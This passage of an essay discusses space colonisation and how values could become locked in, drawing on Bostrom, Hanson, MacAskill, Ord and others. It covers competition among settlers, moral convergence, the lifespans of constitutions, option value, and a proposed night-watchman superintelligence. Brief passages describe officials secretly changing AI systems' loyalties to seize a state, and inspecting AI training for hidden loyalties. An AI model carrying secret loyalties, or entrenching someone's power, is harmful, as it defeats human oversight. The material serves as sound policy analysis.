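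Bostrom proposes changing the conditions of competition, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising eudaemonic minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose influence. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, an AI, a dictatorship or a stable alliance.

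He also describes a more destructive route by which some eudaemonic minds might survive. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some eudaemonic minds might happen to join the winning side in a war, and their allies could not abandon them afterwards. Survival would then depend on early bargains as well as efficiency.

### Spread first, pursue other goals later

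One reply to Hanson is that settlers who care about something other than spreading can race just as hard and pursue their real goal afterwards. If one group wants to fill the universe with happy people, another wants only to spread, and both set out at about the same time, the first can send the same probes as the second with a few extra instructions for after the race.

The instructions for the extra goal would weigh almost nothing. A probe already needs a huge amount of data to run an AI, navigate and build an industry, so the instructions might increase its storage by one part in a billion. Since storage is only a small part of the probe, the probe's speed might fall by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the group with the extra goal would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. A group that cared only about speed would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain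 a lead of 10 light-years, but the affectable universe extends only about 16.5 billion light-years.

In the table above, patient settlers would launch all 1,024 probes, as the pure racers do. But they could leave a copy of themselves behind to build a civilisation on whatever the launch had not used, including billions of years of starlight. Holding back resources that could have gone into probes slows settlers down, and settlers with other goals need not do that while the race lasts.

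Patient settlers need to defend what they leave behind, and their goals have to survive many generations of racing without value drift. If the fastest settlers take whole star systems apart for a tiny gain in speed, the patient ones must either waste some matter in the same way or lose some of the stars ahead. An agreement to waste less would benefit everyone who wants matter for some other purpose, but not a settler that values spreading for its own sake. The others could contain that settler only by force, or by making sure that nobody built it.

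### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Another proposal is to separate deliberation, the process of working out what we want, from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob each tell an AI to acquire resources and keep its owner safe. They can then think and talk for as long as they like before deciding what their AIs should do with the resources. Neither has to become a ruthless competitor to avoid losing to the other.

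Alice could think for 10,000 years before sending her decision, and the message could still reach all settlers who travelled at 99% of the speed of light. But the settlers would have to wait for it and obey it.

It may not be possible to separate learning from competing, because Alice and Bob learn from each other by talking, and each can also use the conversation to manipulate the other. If Alice fears that Bob's AI will soon be much more persuasive than hers, she has a reason to rush. Before they know who will win, both might promise to treat the loser well, but the winner has less reason to promise this once the result is clear. Competition also corrects some mistakes. If people keep their resources however badly they reason, a group with absurd beliefs could control a galaxy indefinitely.

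### When every goal competes equally well

Both replies are special cases of the broader claim that capable agents compete equally well whatever they ultimately want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list this among the conditions that might together make the world's values stable by default. If any strategy that works for one group works for all the others, a group that starts with 1% of the resources should expect to end up with about 1%. The initial division would then largely determine how much influence each set of values has in the long run.

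Some goals might compete less well than others, for several reasons. A group that refuses to lie or cause suffering has fewer strategies to choose from. One that cares about biological humans has to protect fragile bodies, while an enemy may have nothing comparable to protect. Settlers who do not mind value drift do not have to use resources to prevent it. Groups that think before they act may lose to more reckless ones, and some ideas may spread easily for reasons unrelated to their merits.

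The effect of a small disadvantage depends on how often it compounds. Suppose two groups begin with equal shares and one gains 5% on the other in each generation of colonies. After three generations, about as many as Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs, the shares are 54% and 46%. After 750 generations, the number of 100-light-year flights needed to reach the far side of the galaxy, the ratio between them is nearly 8 million billion to one. Selection would therefore have little effect if the first senders launched directly at most of their targets, but an enormous effect if their descendants spread in short hops.

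| Position | Variation among settlers | Enforcement | Cost of holding other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's race | Some settlers always put speed first | Nobody can enforce claims to empty stars | Any resources held back from launching reduce speed |
| Spread first | Copies keep their goals throughout the race | Settlers can defend the systems they leave behind | Carrying an unused goal costs almost nothing |
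| Let AI compete | Owners may change their minds, but not because of competition | AI can protect its owners from attack and manipulation | An obedient AI competes about as well as any other |
| Equal competence | Values may differ, but no set of values spreads faster | The same rules and opportunities apply to everyone | None |

The claim of equal competence is too strong as it stands. In Hanson's model, even a small loss of speed has a very long time to accumulate. But if settlers copy themselves accurately and can defend their stars, selection still seems unlikely to remove most differences in goals before the affectable universe is full. This is less certain if holding a star system takes most of its output, because settlers would then have to keep competing after the race had ended.

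### The case for moral convergence

Even without competition, settlers might come to want the same things by reflecting on their values. Much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could help them find out who is right. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection.

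Convergence seems most natural if moral realism is true, that is, if some moral claims are correct whatever anyone believes. Careful thinkers who start from different places might then discover the same moral truths, much as they discover the same mathematics. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their draft readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. On this view, the dictator would work out what was valuable, come to care about it and mostly succeed in bringing it about, so it would hardly matter who sent the first probes.

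MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would agree, whether they would be right, and whether they would act on their conclusions. The fourth premise would fail if everyone agreed and acted on their conclusions, even false ones, because the starting point would then make no difference.

### Reasons to expect disagreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why agreement today is weak evidence of agreement later. One is that nearly everyone wants health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they will have to choose between things they want for their own sake. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible might aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss, in which people have hardly any meaningful preferences left. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences might consider that a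 disaster.

People also hide or change unusual views under pressure. The Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a divine revelation that matched the demands of the American government. Prevailing values may have become more liberal for similar reasons, or because liberal societies had stronger economies when those economies depended on human labour. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the trend to continue once AI does the work.

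We may also seem to agree because we have not thought for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. If two people leave the same spot in random directions and walk in straight lines, they will be about 13 metres apart on average after each has walked 10 metres, but 127 miles apart after 100 miles. Future people could also redesign their minds and take advice from different AI systems, which would give their views even more ways to diverge.

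If moral realism is true, agreement is more likely, but people might not act on the true morality, because it could seem alien or demand great sacrifices. If moral beliefs do not motivate people by themselves, people could accept the truth and ignore it. If moral beliefs do motivate them, they might avoid learning the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who dislike hearing about a duty to give to charity may already be doing something like this.

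If no moral truth exists independently of our attitudes, there is no single set of values that everyone would reach through reflection. People might still remove contradictions and factual mistakes from their views, but they would have to decide which intuitions to keep and how much to let an argument change their minds. Two people who wanted to maximise happiness could still disagree about which experiences are the happiest and what kind of mind can have the most of them. A small difference between their answers could lead them to fill a galaxy with very different beings.

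Greater wealth might encourage people to spend more on others, because most people's own needs are easier to satisfy than their moral aims. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's billionaires together have about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it does not suggest that wealth automatically makes people generous.

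### Settlers who refuse to reflect

Moral convergence would make the starting point irrelevant only if everyone with lasting power reflected and acted on their conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually behave in much the same way. If so, their claim that many values could be stable would apply only to institutions that refuse to pursue some philosophical questions. They hope such institutions would be rare.

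But AI could make a refusal to reconsider permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith, and a political extremist who makes loyalty to a party irrevocable to prove commitment to the cause. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to lock in whatever opinions were respectable at the time. A designer could also build settlers whose views cannot change from the start.

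Suppose that 100 founders each receive an equal share of the stars and nobody can conquer anyone else. Eighty of them reflect and all reach the same conclusion, while the other 20 have each fixed a different ideology. Societies across four fifths of the stars would converge, and the remaining fifth would contain 20 different societies. If one founder who had decided never to reflect received all the stars, there would be no convergence on the conclusion that the 80 founders reached, however strong the arguments for it.

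People might also resist reflection in less extreme ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many people would not want to follow the advice of a version of themselves that had reflected for countless years, because it would seem alien to them. Others might reflect only within limits, for instance by asking an AI how best to apply their religion but never whether it is true. Similarly, politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook.

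A small group of reflective founders could still influence the rest through trade. If most people wanted an ordinary good life in the Milky Way, and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible anywhere, the minority could have all the other galaxies and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if very few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to have any supporters among them. They also worry that one group might try to get its way by threatening to create things another group finds terrible.

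### Meeting other civilisations

Aliens could end an otherwise stable configuration. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that a dominant institution could defend itself, but they regard aliens as the main exception because an alien civilisation might already be more powerful at first contact. If aliens replaced all the settlers from Earth, the choices made at launch would no longer affect the outcome.

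The best-known attempt to estimate when this might happen is the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson and three colleagues published in 2021. In the model, grabby civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Its three parameters are how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time, how common these civilisations are, and how fast they expand.

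The first parameter comes from the idea that evolution had to complete several very unlikely steps before a species like ours could appear. If there were six such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them grows with the sixth power of time, so doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and his colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that no new civilisations can arise once grabby ones have filled the universe, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before then.

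Hanson and his colleagues estimate how common grabby civilisations are by assuming that our date of origin is typical of theirs. Because we see none in the sky, they infer that these civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Light from a slowly spreading civilisation would reach us long before the civilisation did, and we would probably notice the huge region it had altered, but we would have little warning of one that spread almost as fast as light.

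Under these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. If our civilisation became grabby, it would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only about 1/700 of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, so aliens would limit our settlers' territory far more than cosmic expansion would.

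The model is meant to explain only one observation, the date at which humans appeared. If planets around small stars are poor places for life to evolve, we may not be early, and we have much less reason to believe in a deadline. The evolutionary steps may also have been easier than in the model, or most civilisations may never expand. The model's figures help show when contact might matter, but they are not a reliable forecast.

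The initial configuration could survive contact between two civilisations. After hundreds of millions of years, both would probably have reached technological maturity, so neither would have better weapons. If star systems are easy to defend at that level of technology, the two would stop expanding where they met, and their original differences could last. If attackers have the advantage, the larger civilisation might take everything. In either case, by the time they met, the settlers' initial goals and holdings could have shaped millions of galaxies for longer than complex animals have existed on Earth.

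### What would converge and what would not

Settlers are most likely to converge on whatever is useful for almost any purpose. Whether they want to build temples or laboratories, they need energy, metal, accurate copies and a defence against attack. At technological maturity, they would probably use similar solar collectors and probes, because physics determines which designs work best. They would also tend to agree about facts, except where they had made their beliefs impossible to revise.

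Patience may spread for the same reason. People who care about the distant future save more, so their share of wealth grows. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that patient people can care about very different things. A patient tyrant and philanthropist would both save, then spend their wealth in opposite ways.

Convergence is harder to predict for consciousness, pleasure and kindness. If any mind that understands itself well enough to run a colony is conscious, even Hanson's racers would have experiences. If consciousness is unnecessary and uses extra resources, competition might remove it unless founders valued it and had enough resources to keep it. Almost everyone benefits from cooperating with equals, but this does not imply that they would care about beings too weak to offer something in return.

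The settlers' ultimate goals, the kinds of beings they create and their willingness to reconsider are much more likely to depend on the starting point. Where borders lie also depends on who arrived first, provided that defenders can hold them. These differences would be least likely to last if settlers who mutate easily and recognise no common rules competed in a long race, spreading by short hops. They would last longest if accurate copies of the settlers travelled directly to their destinations and could defend them on arrival.

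## Why an established configuration is hard to reverse

Settlers who receive a correction may still be unable or unwilling to act on it. This social half of the third premise applies as much to a colony four light-years away as to one at the edge of the galaxy, since people on Earth have often failed to change institutions even when the leaders lived in the same city.

### Four obstacles to change

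Sometimes nobody has the power to change an established configuration. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a treaty that two countries enforce through AI. Both countries build all their police and military machines to obey the treaty, and each inspects the other's systems to verify this. If both governments regretted the treaty a century later and it had no exit clause, neither could order the machines to stop enforcing it.

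In other cases somebody has the power to reverse a configuration but does not want to. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic services. A few years later, Elizabeth I executed scores of Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Either queen could have been more tolerant. Mary's policy ended because she died and her successor disagreed with her. If she had not aged, she might have kept it for as long as she held the throne.

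Third, the inhabitants may approve because somebody designed them to. The designer could be a dictator who wants loyal subjects, but this could also happen in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and people with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If one child in ten rejects a parent's view, only about 35% of family lines will hold it without a break for ten generations. A colony that designs each generation to share its morality could keep that morality forever, even with free elections.

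Finally, many people may want change but be unable to coordinate. Suppose that 900 of a colony's 1,000 minds want new rules, but each will speak out only after 50 others have. If nobody goes first, the old rules stay. A public event can break such a deadlock. Revolution broke out in France in late February 1848, and several other European regimes fell in March. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) reports that about a fifth of the world's regimes broke down that year. But settlers at different stars would hear of each other's uprisings years late, and a government that monitored all communication might stop the first 50 from speaking.

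Overcoming one obstacle may not be enough. If the machines that enforced the treaty broke down, inhabitants designed to approve of it would repair them.

### Preferences that protect themselves

People who can edit their own minds could also protect the changes they make. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to want both to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

A desire is much harder to remove when the person also wants to keep it. A smoker may gladly take a drug that stops the craving for cigarettes, because he can want to smoke without wanting to go on craving it. The teacher's follower wants to obey and also wants to keep that desire, so if a friend offers to remove it, the follower regards the removal itself as a loss. Evidence that the teacher is a fraud may not help, since the follower wants to keep obeying anyway.

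A follower who wants both to obey a teacher and to keep obeying faces a conflict if the teacher orders them to stop. If the desire to obey is stronger, the teacher can release the follower, and so can anyone who gains control of the teacher. If the desire to keep obeying is stronger, no order can release the follower. Designers of settlers would face the same choice when deciding whether an authorised sender could cancel the settlers' loyalty.

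A self-protecting preference keeps its follower from being persuaded to abandon it, but others could still change it by force, for example by editing the follower's software if they have access. Such preferences are therefore most dangerous in people or AI systems that hold power for a very long time and that nobody else can edit.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler can secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders can also lock in more over time. For example, they might protect only their own positions at first and fix particular laws later.

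Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why leaders might start this process. Leaders can spread the resources it takes over time, and they do not need to have all the technology or know exactly what they want to preserve. They may also need more stability just to live out a natural lifespan, because AI could speed up the inventions and power struggles that cause wars. Once they have set up central enforcement and ways to check their AI systems, making the order last much longer may take few extra resources, although the resources needed could also rise.

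Whether this leads to a very long-lasting order depends on how quickly the risk falls. After n periods, 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years have passed. If the chances of failure in successive periods are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table compares three cases. All start with a 10% chance of failure in the first ten years.

| Periods | Years since the start | Chance of survival if risk stays at 10% per period | If risk falls to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | If risk halves each period |
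|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| 30 | 10.7 billion | 4% | 66% | 81% |

With a constant 10% risk per period, the government almost certainly falls within 10.7 billion years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of survival levels off near 81%, and about nine tenths of the failures happen in the first 70 years. In general, the chance of survival levels off above zero when the failure chances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Here, 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%.

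In the middle case, the risk in period n is 10% divided by n. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the government is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 66% chance of lasting 10.7 billion years. For anyone who cares about billions of years rather than eternity, the total risk over the first 30 or so periods therefore matters more than whether the risks over all periods have a finite sum.

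Even a constant 10% risk per period is harder to achieve than it looks. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk has to halve each time, from about 1% in the first decade to about 2 in 100 billion in the thirtieth period. To halve the risk per period, the government must cut the yearly risk to a quarter each time.

The process also works only against dangers that the rulers can reduce. Suppose something outside their control, such as hostile aliens, has a 1 in a billion chance of overthrowing them each year. Their chance of surviving 10.7 billion years is then at most about 1 in 46,000, however well they deal with other dangers.

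Entrenchment that starts gradually might also serve a good purpose. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a leading country could pause advanced AI development for a month to think, then extend the pause whenever it needed more time.

MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. The liberal values in the United States Constitution have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, its founders may have shaped the very distant future.

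### How long constitutions last

The United States is an unusual case. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every national constitution that came into force in an independent state between 1789 and 2006. They excluded Britain, which has no single written constitution, and found 792. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. They counted a change as a replacement if it did not follow the existing amendment procedure.

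Elkins and colleagues estimated lifespans with event-history analysis, a method also used to study how long patients survive. It treats a constitution still in force as having lasted at least until the end of the study. Leaving such constitutions out would make the average lifespan look too short.

By one estimate, constitutions last an average of 17 years. Half are no longer in force by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 years since. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

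Constitutions become somewhat safer as they age, but much too slowly for escape velocity. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post about a later book by the same researchers, reports that the yearly risk of failure peaks at age 15 and is about a quarter lower by age 50. Half of constitutions fail in their first 18 years, and 62% of the survivors fail in the next 32, even though that period is less than twice as long. The risk per period therefore rises, whereas escape velocity requires it to fall or at least stay the same.

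In Elkins and colleagues' theory, the main threat to a constitution comes from leaders who want more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and introduced another. An AI that controlled the army and was loyal to the 1934 constitution could have stopped him. Even without such an AI, no Mexican president has served a second term under the country's 1917 constitution. Elkins and colleagues attribute this largely to the constitution's great legitimacy.

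Constitutions that are easier to amend last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that 70% of those with fairly easy amendment procedures last at least 50 years, compared with 13% of those with fairly difficult ones. But a constitution that survives by being amended repeatedly may end up with very different rules, so its age overstates how much of the original has lasted.

The figures can also understate how much lasts, because new constitutions copy much from old ones. Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 across 92 features between a replacement constitution and its predecessor (1 would be a perfect match). When a constitution was amended rather than replaced, the correlation between the versions before and after a year with amendments was 0.98. Some of the founders' choices can therefore outlast their document, which is closer to path dependence than to stability.

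### How states and rulers have fallen

Pre-modern states did not become safer with age. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 such states across 5,000 years, which found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A few states lasted much longer than the rest, but the risk did not fall towards zero. Possible causes include environmental damage and growing inequality. If the yearly risk stays level, a state is more likely to end over a longer period.

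A state with no strong enemies may still collapse. In the computer model of Old World history in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30% of states collapse from within when their populations outgrow the opportunities for their elites, and other states annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but all of them collapse internally. The model assumes that this pressure affects every agrarian state, so it is not independent evidence that real empires fell this way. It does show why a world government would not necessarily last longer than the countries it replaced.

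Djuve and colleagues studied more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other territories between 1789 and 2016, and found that the natural death of a leader was the rarest cause of a regime's end. They define a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. Regimes ended most often through coups by soldiers or other insiders, and changes that the rulers guided were also frequent.

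A study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 also supports this. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. When dictators left power in other ways, such as coups and civil wars, the figure was 43%. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since many people who overthrow a dictator also want to overthrow the regime.

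Sandberg's estimate that dictators would rule for only four more years without ageing comes from a statistical model of how a leader's age affects the risk of losing power. He explained the model on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). Dictators last about 12 years on average. Their risk of losing power is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises, partly because of age. Most are removed by people in their own circle. Four extra years would raise the average to 16, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 6%. An even chance of lasting a billion years would require a yearly risk about 90 million times lower.

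Caplan, by contrast, had given an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had worked. Both could be right, because Stalin was not an average dictator. Suppose 2% of dictators who did not age found a way to stay in power permanently, while the others lasted 16 years on average. A country that always had a dictator would get a permanent one after about 800 years on average.

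Studies of regime survival also leave out much of what changes when a leader dies. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin, but his successors ended the mass terror. Ageing may therefore matter more for a regime's policies than for its survival.

### Which causes of failure AI might remove

AI would protect a dictator most against coups and revolts, because AI systems that reliably shared his goals would not turn against him and could monitor everyone else. But the danger would then come from whoever builds or updates those systems. An official who secretly changed the systems' loyalties could take over the whole state at once, without the support of any generals.

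Disasters would also be less threatening. The worst natural catastrophes endanger civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust that blocks sunlight for years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy until the dust settled.

New technology has often changed what people value. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. This source of change ends at technological maturity. Even before then, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that an invention could help a powerless group overthrow a dominant coalition with loyal AI. Their argument is weaker for a young colony whose groups are roughly equal in strength.

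Outsiders can undermine a regime without invading. Japan had almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet visited in 1853. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Colonies that could receive each other's broadcasts might weaken one another's regimes in the same way, even if no colony could conquer its neighbour. A ruler who wanted to prevent this would have to control communications as well as weapons.

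AI does not stop rulers from deciding to change their own regime. It could make such reforms easier, because officials could no longer obstruct them. A ruler who had not adopted self-protecting preferences might change their mind after 1,000 years and have enough power to act on it. Conflict within the elite might also continue. Designers could build settlers that do not compete for status, but if they failed, copying could produce rival claimants much faster than human families did.

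Value drift and flaws shared by many copies would also remain, and human history offers little evidence about either, so it is a poor guide to how long an AI-run order would last. It is better evidence against assuming that an order that survives its first few decades will keep getting safer. None of the constitutions, states or dictators in these studies became safer fast enough to reach escape velocity, and an AI civilisation would need some specific advantage they lacked to do so.

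### The value of keeping an option open

If reversal is this difficult, there may be a reason to delay fixing a configuration even when it looks good on average. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be in its natural state. A society can develop preserved land later but cannot restore the wilderness once it has developed it. Preservation therefore has extra value, because people may learn something that changes their decision. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

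Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

An example with two periods shows how this works. A government can launch probes now with permanent rules, or wait one period and then decide. Launching now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the probes turn out to be worth 100 if the rules are good, which has a 60% chance, and −100 if they are bad. Not launching is worth nothing. The average second-period value is

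0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Launching now is therefore worth 30 in total. A planner who uses only the average will value a later launch at 20 and launch immediately. But suppose the government will know by the second period whether the rules are good. It can then launch only if they are, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The option value is 60 − 20 = 40, which exceeds the lost benefit of 10.

Whether waiting is better than launching now depends on how much the government can learn. If waiting gives it an answer that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, waiting is worth 40 and is still the better choice. At 70% accuracy, waiting is worth 30, the same as launching now. If the government learns nothing, waiting is worth only 20.

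Waiting also depends on the option to launch later staying open. Suppose a rival might launch during the delay, claim the same stars permanently and produce an outcome worth −100. Waiting is then better only if the chance of this happening is below about 19%. Waiting can therefore be as irreversible as launching when there is a rival. The expansion of the universe is a much weaker reason to hurry, since it puts only about one galaxy in 5 billion out of reach each year.

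Economists have found other exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for flexibility holds more widely than people generally recognise, but can fail when decision-makers are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

Delaying a decision also has option value only for someone who might change their mind. The follower who wants to keep obeying the teacher would see no value in delaying a permanent decision in the teacher's favour, because no discovery would change their choice. If such a person controlled the first launch, the argument for waiting could be correct and still not affect what happened.

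## Ways to keep later change possible

Waiting keeps options open only if nobody launches in the meantime, so someone has to be able to stop a launch. Some proposals would delay all settlement until people have thought about it longer. Others would divide the stars in a way that allows later correction, or send an enforcer with the settlers.

### Waiting before launch

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes a future in three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of destroying itself to a very low level and keeps it there. It then takes as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. It acts on its conclusions only after that. Ordinary life would go on during the reflection, but people would hold off on irreversible steps, such as launching self-copying probes.

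MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not settled on an ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future. It would face little risk of catastrophe, contain many moral views, and make decisions by argument and bargaining. A long reflection is one form this could take. Nobody would have to design the whole arrangement in advance. A society can bootstrap by taking a small step that makes it better at choosing the next one. One example would be a month-long pause in AI development that a leading country keeps extending. A first agreement on space could similarly ban launches beyond the solar system for five years and set a date for talks about what comes next.

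Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. It also suggests agreements that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the economy in space reaching 1% of Earth's. Countries might find these easier to sign now than later, because before a race is decided, each side may prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. A side that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

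### What a delay would cost

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated how many lives would be lost by delaying space colonisation. He estimated that one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10¹³ stars. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

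Bostrom nevertheless reckoned that delaying departure by more than 10 million years would be worth it if the delay cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. This is because the stars will shine for billions of years, and 10 million years is only 1% of a billion.

Ord's figure for the expansion of the universe gives a similar answer, since one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year and losing 1% of them takes about 50 million years. The table compares this loss with the effect of a small risk created by waiting, such as a war or an unauthorised launch.

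| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of disaster, if waiting adds a risk of 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 63% |
| 50 million years | 1 in 100 | practically certain |

A one-in-a-million yearly risk of a disaster that would ruin everything is an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the yearly loss from galaxies moving out of reach. The case for a long wait therefore depends almost entirely on how safe the waiting period is.

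Bostrom's calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss. Someone who cares only about people already alive would not mind starlight going unused, but would mind any delay that kept those people from benefiting from new technology. A ban on interstellar probes need not cause such a delay, since it would not restrict medicine or industry near the Sun.

### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post that a long reflection would need a world authority, which would probably entrench itself. It would have to stop everyone on Earth from taking irreversible steps, which means watching anyone who could build a probe. It would also have to decide when people had reflected for long enough, and its officials could always find a reason to go on. If such an authority had a 1% chance in each decade of making itself permanent, the risk would be about 5% over a 50-year wait but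 63% over 1,000 years.

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with very narrow duties. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which only protects people from violence and theft. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing towards superintelligence, each afraid of what the other would do with it. They agree instead on written duties for a single AI more capable than any other, and both inspect its training to check that nobody has given it secret loyalties. The AI prevents invasions and large biological attacks. It also blocks or audits any other AI that could challenge it, and keeps improving itself so that other systems can safely become more capable too.

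Neyman's night-watchman would also block early claims to space. He compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada to the other powers in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because those governments did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving up. If Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe in the same way and tried to send probes there, the night-watchman would stop the probes. Neyman has not worked out how it would later open space to claims.

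He thinks this arrangement can avoid being a lock-in event, because the AI only keeps the peace and the world's major powers could agree to amend its duties or retire it. The conditions for changing or retiring it should not name the United States or China, since either might be unimportant a century later. The arrangement partly answers Hanson, because an AI with no stake in the outcome of the reflection has less reason to prolong it than a government has. But if ending the arrangement requires consensus, any major power that benefits from it can keep everyone near the Sun indefinitely.

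A reader commenting on Neyman's proposal points out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI forbids war, the result of a negotiation depends on what happens when it fails. On Earth, everyone could keep what they have, but that default doesn't work for the stars, which nobody owns. If nobody may launch after talks fail, the advantage goes to countries that are content to stay, whereas if anyone may launch, it goes to those with the fastest probes. Somebody would have to choose between these rules when the AI is built, although waiting was meant to postpone such choices.

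### What space law allows

Current law restricts claims to other worlds but has no procedure for granting them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. Article VI requires states to authorise private activities in space and to supervise them continuously. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) argues that purely private settlements fit the treaty because they do not extend any state's sovereignty. Even if that is right, supervision would hardly work at another star, because a regulator on Earth would learn of every violation at least four years late.

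The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but states that the United States is not claiming the bodies themselves. This distinction makes sense when a company digs up some ice on the Moon, but it would mean very little if a company dismantled Mercury, because the company would end up owning all of the planet's material.

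The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system the common heritage of mankind, and bars anyone from owning them while they are still in place. According to Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon* (2026), 18 countries have ratified it, not including the United States, Russia or China. Reason argues that nobody will invest in asteroid mining if other countries can demand a share of the profits.

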